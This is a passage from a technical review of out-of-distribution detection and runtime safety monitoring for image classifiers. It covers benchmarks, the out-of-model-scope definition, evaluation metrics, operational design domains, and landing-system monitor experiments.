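where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A value of zero means that z contains nothing about the expression. Choosing only happy and sad faces for training doesn't help, because if expression and identity are independent, this choice makes no difference to what the network learns about identity.

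Real networks don't compress so perfectly, and the two parts are rarely quite independent. The paper therefore adds a weaker result, based on a standard inequality from information theory. The lowest possible error rate rises as the representation contains less information about the label.

The paper introduces the Adjacent OOD benchmark to test for label blindness. The benchmark uses datasets whose classes look alike. For each dataset, a random quarter of the classes is treated as unknown and the model trains on the rest. This is repeated with three random splits. Researchers in open-set recognition had long held out classes from a single dataset, although the paper calls the task new. The paper adds a selection of datasets in which known and unknown inputs overlap heavily, and a comparison with methods that don't use labels.

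The three datasets cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models, and 101 kinds of food. The table gives average AUROC for five of the ten methods tested.

| Method | What it learns from | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Known classes, with labels | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| SimCLR, which matches altered copies, with Mahalanobis distance | Known classes, without labels | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
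| Predicting how far an image has been rotated, with Mahalanobis distance | Known classes, without labels | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion model that fills in hidden parts of an image | Known classes, without labels | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CLIPN, a vision-language model | Captioned pictures from elsewhere | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Most results without labels are close to chance, as the theory predicts. The same kinds of method do well on far-OOD benchmarks, where they can use differences unrelated to the labels. CLIPN did well on cars and food, probably because its training captions often name them. It did worse than chance on faces. Captions also use words such as "angry" for things other than faces, including a picture of a fist.

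Labels helped, but the detector that used them still had an FPR95 of 88% on faces, 89% on cars and 81% on food. This may be partly because the networks were trained from scratch on images of only 64 by 64 pixels. Vaze and colleagues used the same car dataset, held out half of its classes, and started from a network pre-trained on photographs of places. Their classifier was 97% accurate on the known cars. On a measure that can't exceed AUROC, because it also requires the correct label for known cars, it scored 0.92 with the easier unknown cars and 0.81 with the harder ones. Labelled training can therefore achieve a higher AUROC with these cars than the earlier 0.69.

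### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

The car results fit a pattern that Vaze and colleagues found across many classifiers, in which those with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones. They trained small networks in three ways on the usual open-set benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This correlation comes partly from differences between the datasets, since an easy dataset raises both measures. But the two were also correlated on ImageNet alone, across networks of many designs, at 0.88 for the hard unknown classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among networks of a single design, ResNet, the correlation was at least 0.99 for both.

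Better classifier training can improve the simplest detector, the maximum softmax probability. On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown, its published AUROC was 0.58. Longer training, more varied images and other standard techniques raised it to 0.83. The same changes raised ARPL+CS, a specialised open-set method, from 0.78 to 0.83. Much of the apparent progress in open-set methods may therefore have come from better training of the underlying classifier.

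Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers give probabilities that better match how often they are right. This can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier's probabilities can be perfectly accurate for known classes and still be high for an unknown one. A simpler possibility is that a network that separates its known classes more precisely has learned finer features, and some of these also distinguish unknown classes.

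More recent work shows that a more accurate classifier isn't always better at detecting unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues expected two transformer networks, with accuracies of about 81% and 82% on ImageNet-1K, to detect unknown classes better than a ResNet with 76%. The transformers did no better, possibly because researchers had designed most of the detection scores for networks like ResNet. ASH and ReAct, the two scores that worked best on the ResNet, performed much worse on the transformers.

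In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the network design fixed by using 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. They tested 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets. Detection at first improved with the network's accuracy, but declined when advanced training methods raised accuracy above that of the standard version. The best detector also depended on how the network had been trained.

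Some training methods improve both classification accuracy and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%, and the near-OOD AUROC of the ASH detector from 0.78 to 0.82. It seems reasonable to replace a poor classifier before looking for a better detector, but a builder can't assume that each further gain in accuracy will also improve detection.

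### How far outliers and pre-trained models help

Detectors often work in practice, which is the best argument against pessimism. The impossibility theorems apply to algorithms that must handle every unknown class of some broad kind, including the hardest ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may be easier than that, which would explain good benchmark results such as the AUROC of 0.96 on the easier ImageNet datasets. Developers can also use data from outside the known classes, by training on outliers or by starting from a model pretrained on much broader data.

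Wang and colleagues' tests suggested that outliers used in training help most when they resemble the inputs that arrive later. Outlier Exposure trains a network to give every known label the same probability on the outliers. Zhang and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and outliers similar to one of the near-OOD test sets, and found that it raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88. On far-OOD data it reached only 0.81, and several methods that used no outliers did better. In Li and colleagues' tests, Outlier Exposure also lowered accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by more than ten points.

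Adding a class for everything else has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, then tested it on the other 96 classes of CIFAR-100. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they look like cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

Pre-trained models are a stronger reply, because they learn features that classifying a small set of known classes doesn't require. Li and colleagues repeated the oracle test on 12 models, up to the largest version of DINOv2. Even with that model's features, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and no existing score came close to the oracle. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that scale doesn't solve the problem. But it also suggests that large models already represent most of what separates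 these unknown classes from the known ones, and that much of the remaining difficulty is choosing a score without seeing any unknown examples.

CLIP has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues found that it was much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier at detecting far-OOD data, but had no clear advantage on near-OOD data. They used only two simple scores, so the same model might detect OOD data better with better scores.

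A model's pre-training may have included the "unknown" classes, so good results with pre-trained models don't show that a detector can recognise an unknown class from known classes alone. One transformer that Vaze and colleagues tested was unusually good at detection for its classification accuracy, but its pre-training had included some of the "unknown" classes. This overlap is useful to someone building a classifier, since a model pre-trained on images of horses is a sensible basis for a cat-dog classifier that should reject them.

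The advantage disappears for classes that nobody has seen. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* gives the example of a disease that first appears after a collection of diseases has been assembled. Scans of the new disease may look much like scans of a known one, and no existing outliers or pre-training data can include them.

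## Is this the right definition for safe deployment?

Even if a detector recognised every input outside the classifier's label set, including every new disease, the classifier would sometimes mistake one known disease for another. The detector would accept those scans because their true labels are in Y. Such mistakes can harm a patient, as can misclassifying a new disease. Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is the wrong goal for safety, and that researchers should judge detectors by how well they catch the classifier's errors, whatever the cause.

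### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A runtime monitor checks a model in use and discards outputs that appear unsafe. An OOD detector can serve as one. The argument against judging such a monitor by how well it detects OOD inputs has five steps.

1. A runtime monitor exists to stop wrong outputs before they affect the rest of the system.
2. Unknown classes are only one source of wrong outputs, because classifiers also make mistakes on known classes.
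3. A monitor can therefore reject every input from an unknown class and still let wrong outputs through.
4. Researchers can measure directly how many errors a monitor catches, since they have labelled test data and can run the classifier on it.
5. So they should measure that, instead of using OOD detection as a stand-in.

Let f(x) be the model's answer for input x and Ω(x) the correct answer. Guérin and colleagues define the model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

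D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input outside D_f is out-of-model-scope, and a perfect monitor would reject exactly those inputs. Scope depends on the trained model. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the photograph is outside that classifier's scope even though "cat" is in Y, and a better classifier with the same labels might get it right. A photograph of a horse is outside the scope of every cat-dog classifier. Every input that is OOD under the label-disjoint definition is also out-of-model-scope, but not the other way round. A photograph of a dog in fog needs no special rule, because it is in scope if the classifier labels it "dog".

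The first three steps are sound, but the fourth is harder to satisfy than it looks because it requires a correct answer for every input. Guérin and colleagues call their setting unambiguous and criticize OOD detection because nobody can say whether a very bright photograph still shows a dog. But their setting has the same problem, since nobody can tell whether the answer "dog" is an error without knowing whether the photograph shows a dog.

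Lucky guesses are another difficulty. When thick fog hides the animal, a classifier may still guess correctly for half of the pictures. A perfect monitor would have to accept the correct guesses and reject the rest, which it could not do from the pictures alone.

### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested their argument on three image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each collection with nine OOD sets and used two networks for each of the 27 pairings. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained the original test images made brighter, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors.

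They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. It rejected every OOD image and accepted all the others. They then measured its precision, the share of rejected images that the classifier had misclassified, and its recall, the share of the classifier's errors that the detector rejected.

The perfect detector's precision was always 1 on new classes, as the definition guarantees. Its median recall was below 0.93, so in most cases it accepted more than 7% of the classifier's errors. Its recall was even lower on altered and attacked images, and its precision also fell because the classifier was right about many of the images the detector rejected.

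The figure of 0.93 depends on how many OOD images the test contains. If a share a of all inputs comes from unknown classes, and the classifier is wrong on a share e of the others, a perfect detector of unknown classes has

recall = a / [a + (1 − a)e]

As an illustration, take e to be 7%. This is a realistic rate for CIFAR-10, on which two networks from the same source had accuracies of 93% and 92% according to Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*

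| Inputs from unknown classes | Share of all errors caught | Error rate on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 7% |
| 5% | 43% | 7% |
| 1% | 13% | 7% |

The detector is perfect in every row, but it catches a smaller share of the errors when unknown classes are rare, because most errors then involve known classes. A less accurate classifier also lowers this share. With the 27% error rate that both networks had on CIFAR-100, recall would be 79% even if half the inputs came from unknown classes.

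The last column shows what the detector achieves. Without it, the error rate would be 53.5% in the first row and about 8% in the last. With it, the error rate is 7% however many unknown inputs arrive, provided that inputs from known classes resemble the test data. A builder can measure that 7% before release, but usually can't predict how often unknown classes will appear. A perfect detector would therefore let the builder reliably estimate accuracy in use from test accuracy, although a 7% error rate may still be far too high.

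Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis score and ReAct. The rankings changed when they judged the monitors on detecting the model's errors instead of OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which rejects an input whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, had the highest recall of errors but not of OOD inputs. ReAct's benefits were also clearer when the target was errors. These comparisons pool new classes with altered and attacked images, so they don't show how much the rankings would change if new classes were the only threat.

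Choosing errors as the target also affects how to build a monitor. Builders normally fit the monitor to all the training data, including images the classifier gets wrong. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these can stretch the boxes that Outside-the-Box draws. When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified images, the average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and precision stayed at about 0.68.

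### A test that stays the same for every classifier

Guérin and colleagues concede that new classes are better defined than other kinds of OOD input. Researchers can sort a set of images once, by whether their labels are in Y, and use the result for every classifier with that label set. If the goal is instead to reject images the classifier gets wrong, they need a separate list for each classifier.

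Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, agree that monitors should detect failures. They object that OOD tests reward a detector for accepting inputs from known classes even when the classifier gets them wrong. But they also explain that testing for failures makes methods hard to compare, because some methods change the classifier as well as the score. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, and so appear better at detecting errors.

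Suppose two systems each answer the same four questions, and we list their answers from most to least confident.

| System | Answers | AUROC for detecting errors | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, right, wrong, right | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| B | right, right, wrong, wrong | 1 | 0.21 |

System B makes twice as many errors as A, but it has a perfect AUROC because its errors are its two least confident answers. The measure in the last column, which Jaeger and colleagues recommend, also reflects the number of errors. It is the average error rate as the system accepts only its most confident answer, then its top two, and so on. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4 for A, and 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2 for B. Lower is better, so A does better on this measure.

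This allows fair comparisons of whole systems, but the result no longer describes the monitor alone, and it still depends on the mix of test inputs. Jaeger and colleagues think failures are the right target, but they make an exception to measure performance on new classes separately. They remove misclassified images of known classes before scoring because, they say, those errors would otherwise obscure how well a method handles new classes.

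The error-based approach still needs OOD data. Dang and colleagues judge monitors only by whether they catch the model's errors, but test them on new classes, altered images and attacks because errors are more likely there.

### Errors that do different kinds of harm

Counting errors gives a mistake on an unknown class the same weight as any other mistake. But a builder who knows that a classifier sometimes confuses two known diseases can warn doctors or order a second test, and it is harder to prepare for a disease that nobody has thought of.

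The right response can also depend on the cause. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes whose classes don't include dogs. The model can't correctly label a dog crossing the road. If the camera were faulty, the car could switch to a backup, but a second camera wouldn't help a model with no label for dogs. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise against any response to a new class that relies on getting a better prediction. The car might, for example, slow down for any obstacle it can't identify.

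Which monitor is better can depend on how harmful errors on unknown classes are compared with errors on known ones. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7% of inputs from known classes. Monitor A catches 90% of inputs from unknown classes and 30% of the errors on known ones. Monitor B catches 70% of each. Both reject the same number of correct answers. The table gives the total harm from the errors each monitor misses per 100 inputs, counting an error on a known class as 1.

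| Inputs from unknown classes | Cost of an error on an unknown class | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 7.5 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 10 | 9.7 | 17.0 |

B is better only in the first row. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports the same kind of reversal among real methods, whose ranking varied with the share of OOD data, the relative weight given to the two kinds of error, and the source of the OOD data. Improving OOD detection also often worsened performance on the combined task.

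Guérin and colleagues could accept all this by giving each error its own weight. But a builder would then need to know separately how well the monitor catches errors on unknown classes, which a label-disjoint test measures.

### Do both kinds of error leave the same signal?

One monitor could serve both purposes if it gave similar scores to misclassified inputs and unknown ones. Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-classified Samples*, studied unified open-set recognition, in which a system should accept only the inputs it classifies correctly. They trained a network to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and took images of unknown classes from Tiny ImageNet. The table gives AUROC for the maximum softmax probability.

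| Groups to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified known images and unknown images | 0.85 |
| Correctly classified known images and misclassified known images | 0.86 |
| Misclassified known images and unknown images | 0.51 |
| All known images and unknown images (ordinary OOD detection) | 0.76 |
| Correctly classified known images and all others (the unified task) | 0.85 |

The score barely separated misclassified images from unknown ones. Ordinary OOD detection counts this as a failure because it requires the detector to accept the misclassified images. The 0.76 is the average of the first and third figures, weighted by the 73% of known images that the classifier got right and the 27% that it got wrong. More accurate classifiers tend to score better on OOD benchmarks partly because they leave fewer misclassified images among the inputs the detector should accept.

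Detecting images of unknown classes and detecting errors on known classes are different problems. Cen and colleagues found that the features of misclassified images were more like those of correctly classified images than those of unknown ones, so the network contained information that the softmax score didn't use. Training on outliers made it easier to separate unknown images from correctly classified ones, but it didn't help separate correct answers from errors on known classes, and sometimes made that harder. Starting from a pre-trained network helped with both.

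*OpenMix* (2023) describes networks as typically more confident about misclassified images of known classes than about images from a different distribution, which would make errors on known classes harder to catch. Cen and colleagues found about equal confidence in their experiment. The two results may differ because of the choice of OOD images, since far-OOD data are usually easier to detect.

### Systems that aim to catch both

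Hendrycks and Gimpel already tested their baseline on both misclassified and OOD inputs, but as separate problems. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, combine them with covariate shift. They give each test input x with true label y a second label z, which states what the monitor should do:

- z = +1 (accept) if f(x) = y
- z = −1 (reject) if f(x) ≠ y

This is the out-of-model-scope target in different notation, though Averly and Chao report results for each source of error as well.

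The ImageNet-1K classifiers tested included an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP model with a similar network. The ResNet-50 classified about 24% of sketches correctly, and CLIP about 36%. For a collection of images in other artistic styles, the ResNet-50 classified 36% correctly and CLIP 61%. The right decision for a particular sketch can therefore differ between the two classifiers.

The maximum softmax probability was the best of five scores at detecting errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with every classifier tested, and generally the best at separating right from wrong answers on altered photographs. No score was clearly the best at detecting unknown classes. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields on a range of data, including tissue samples and wildlife photographs, and also found that the simple maximum softmax probability was the best overall.

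Averly and Chao suggest a small change to the detection threshold that helps even when the goal is to reject unknown classes. The usual threshold accepts 95% of all inputs from known classes, including some the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao set it to accept 95% of the correctly classified ones. Detectors tend to score these as more familiar, so the threshold can be stricter. With this change, all five detectors accepted fewer inputs from unknown classes. They also rejected more inputs from known classes, but the classifier had misclassified most of those.

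Another approach adds OOD inputs to selective classification, also called classification with a reject option. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) notes that ordinary OOD detectors tend to reject misclassified inputs, so a test that doesn't account for this can make the detectors look worse than they are.

The best-known method for the combined task, SIRC, combines a score for likely errors on known classes with a score for OOD inputs. In Cen and colleagues' benchmark, its best version had an AUROC of 0.88 on the unified task, versus 0.85 for maximum softmax probability alone. But combining scores doesn't remove the difficulty of learning about unknown classes from known ones. According to *SCOD* (2024), it is futile to look for an efficient learning algorithm for the combined task using only ID data and no assumptions about the distributions.

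A builder can find errors on known classes by running the classifier on held-out data, and can then estimate how many of them the monitor will catch. For unknown classes, the builder has to choose some examples and hope that the ones that arrive later are similar. A single error count doesn't show how much the result depends on that similarity. It seems best to judge a finished system by the total harm from the errors it lets through, and to report its performance on unknown classes separately.

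### The operational design domain

Safety engineers start from a different boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which builders intend a system to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. The idea comes from automated driving. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine learning, and defines the domain as the conditions under which a component is "specifically designed to function as intended".

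The domain matters because engineers have to justify their safety claims in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and those claims apply only within the domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. Its domain excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European signs, even if the training data contains too few examples of them. It also includes European signs the network might fail to learn because of how the developers set up its training.

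None of these boundaries has to match the label set. Suppose a car's domain is European city streets in clear daylight, and its classifier has the labels car, person and bicycle.

| Object and answer | Inside the domain? | True label in Y? | Answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in daylight, labelled "car" | yes | yes | yes |
| Person in daylight, labelled "bicycle" | yes | yes | no |
| Dog crossing the street in daylight, labelled "person" | yes | no | no |
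| Car in a snowstorm, labelled "car" | no | yes | yes |
| Kangaroo on an Australian road, labelled "person" | no | no | no |

A perfect detector under the label-disjoint definition would reject the dog and the kangaroo. A perfect out-of-model-scope monitor would reject those two and the misclassified person. A domain monitor would reject the kangaroo and the car in the snowstorm. It might not need the photograph, since a GPS position and a weather sensor could be enough.

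Rejecting the car in the snowstorm would be a mistake if the only aim were to catch errors. But one correct answer doesn't show that the system works in snow, and the safety case contains no evidence that it does. Similarly, according to the review, an autonomous system may operate safely on OOD inputs, but its builders can't guarantee that it will.

The dog is a different problem. Dogs are common in European cities, so the car's domain includes them, but the builders haven't given the classifier a suitable label. They could add a "dog" label or give the car another way to avoid obstacles. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a laser can measure the distance to an object but can't distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle, and that stopping for every object would make the car much less useful. A detector for unknown classes is most valuable for cases the builders have overlooked, because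 no specific rule covers those cases.

The review also criticises researchers who treat "in-distribution" as "safe". A detector that is right 99% of the time may still leave serious hazards in the remaining 1%, depending on what the rest of the system does with the output. Most OOD research measures the effect on the machine-learning component, but a safety case has to cover the whole system.

### Monitoring an aircraft landing

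In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried all three kinds of monitor together. Their model finds the runway in images from an aircraft that is about to land. The domain specifies the aircraft's position and angle, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and clear daylight. An image of a runway in fog would be outside the domain, although "runway" is still the correct label.

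They define the monitors by what each one examines:

- The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted ranges.
- The OOD monitor checks four properties of the image, such as brightness, against the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor checks whether values inside the network resemble those from its correct detections.

In this scheme, an OOD monitor can't use the network's features or outputs, because unusual values in them might come from either the input or the model. Dario and colleagues therefore classify most published OOD detectors, including ReAct and the maximum softmax probability, as out-of-model-scope monitors. They also count an input as OOD only if it is inside the domain.

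Only 7,868 of the 12,212 available training images, or 64%, were within the domain's permitted positions and angles, so Dario and colleagues removed the others. They then tested the system on 2,212 computer-generated images of runways that weren't in the training data, and the model made an error on 20% of them. The table converts their results into shares of the model's wrong and correct answers.

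| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since each catches errors that the others miss. But the first two did little better than a monitor that rejected images at random, which would reject equal shares of wrong and correct answers. This matters less for the domain monitor, because its job is to enforce the agreed conditions, not to predict errors. All three together still missed about half the errors, and Dario and colleagues acknowledge that systems with so many false alarms aren't ready for safety-critical use.

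The results were different on images corrupted with fog, blur, noise or changes in brightness. At the highest brightness, the model was wrong on about 60% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting every image. With the mildest noise, it rejected almost every image, although the model was still right on about 68% of them. The out-of-model-scope monitor rejected far fewer correct answers, but it caught only about a third of the errors at the highest brightness and an eighth with the mildest noise. Judging monitors by the model's errors therefore doesn't mean that the best signal always comes from inside the model.

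Neither experiment included an unknown class. The model has only one label, "runway", and every test image contains a runway, so the results do not show how well any of the monitors would recognise, for example, a road that looks like a runway.

Another landing system comes closer to the label-disjoint definition. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, cite EASA guidance that identifies three things to monitor: a model's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. Their model estimates the positions of a runway's four corners. They address the third item with a monitor that checks whether the model's internal representation contains the features needed for that task.

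Valentin and colleagues call an input "out-of-model-scope" if those features are missing. Guérin and colleagues use the term differently. If a model found all the features but put a corner in the wrong place, Guérin and colleagues would call the input out-of-model-scope, while Valentin and colleagues would consider it in scope.

Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor on image crops that left out all four corners of the runway. The model can't give a correct answer for such an image, much as a classifier can't for an object with no label in Y. Using 34 of 512 internal features, the monitor separated these images from ones containing the runway with an AUROC of 0.96. But it had been trained on other images of both kinds, so the missing runways were a known unknown in Geng and colleagues' terms. An aircraft might also encounter a taxiway or a straight road with runway-like edges, and the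 AUROC of 0.96 is not evidence that the monitor would reject those.
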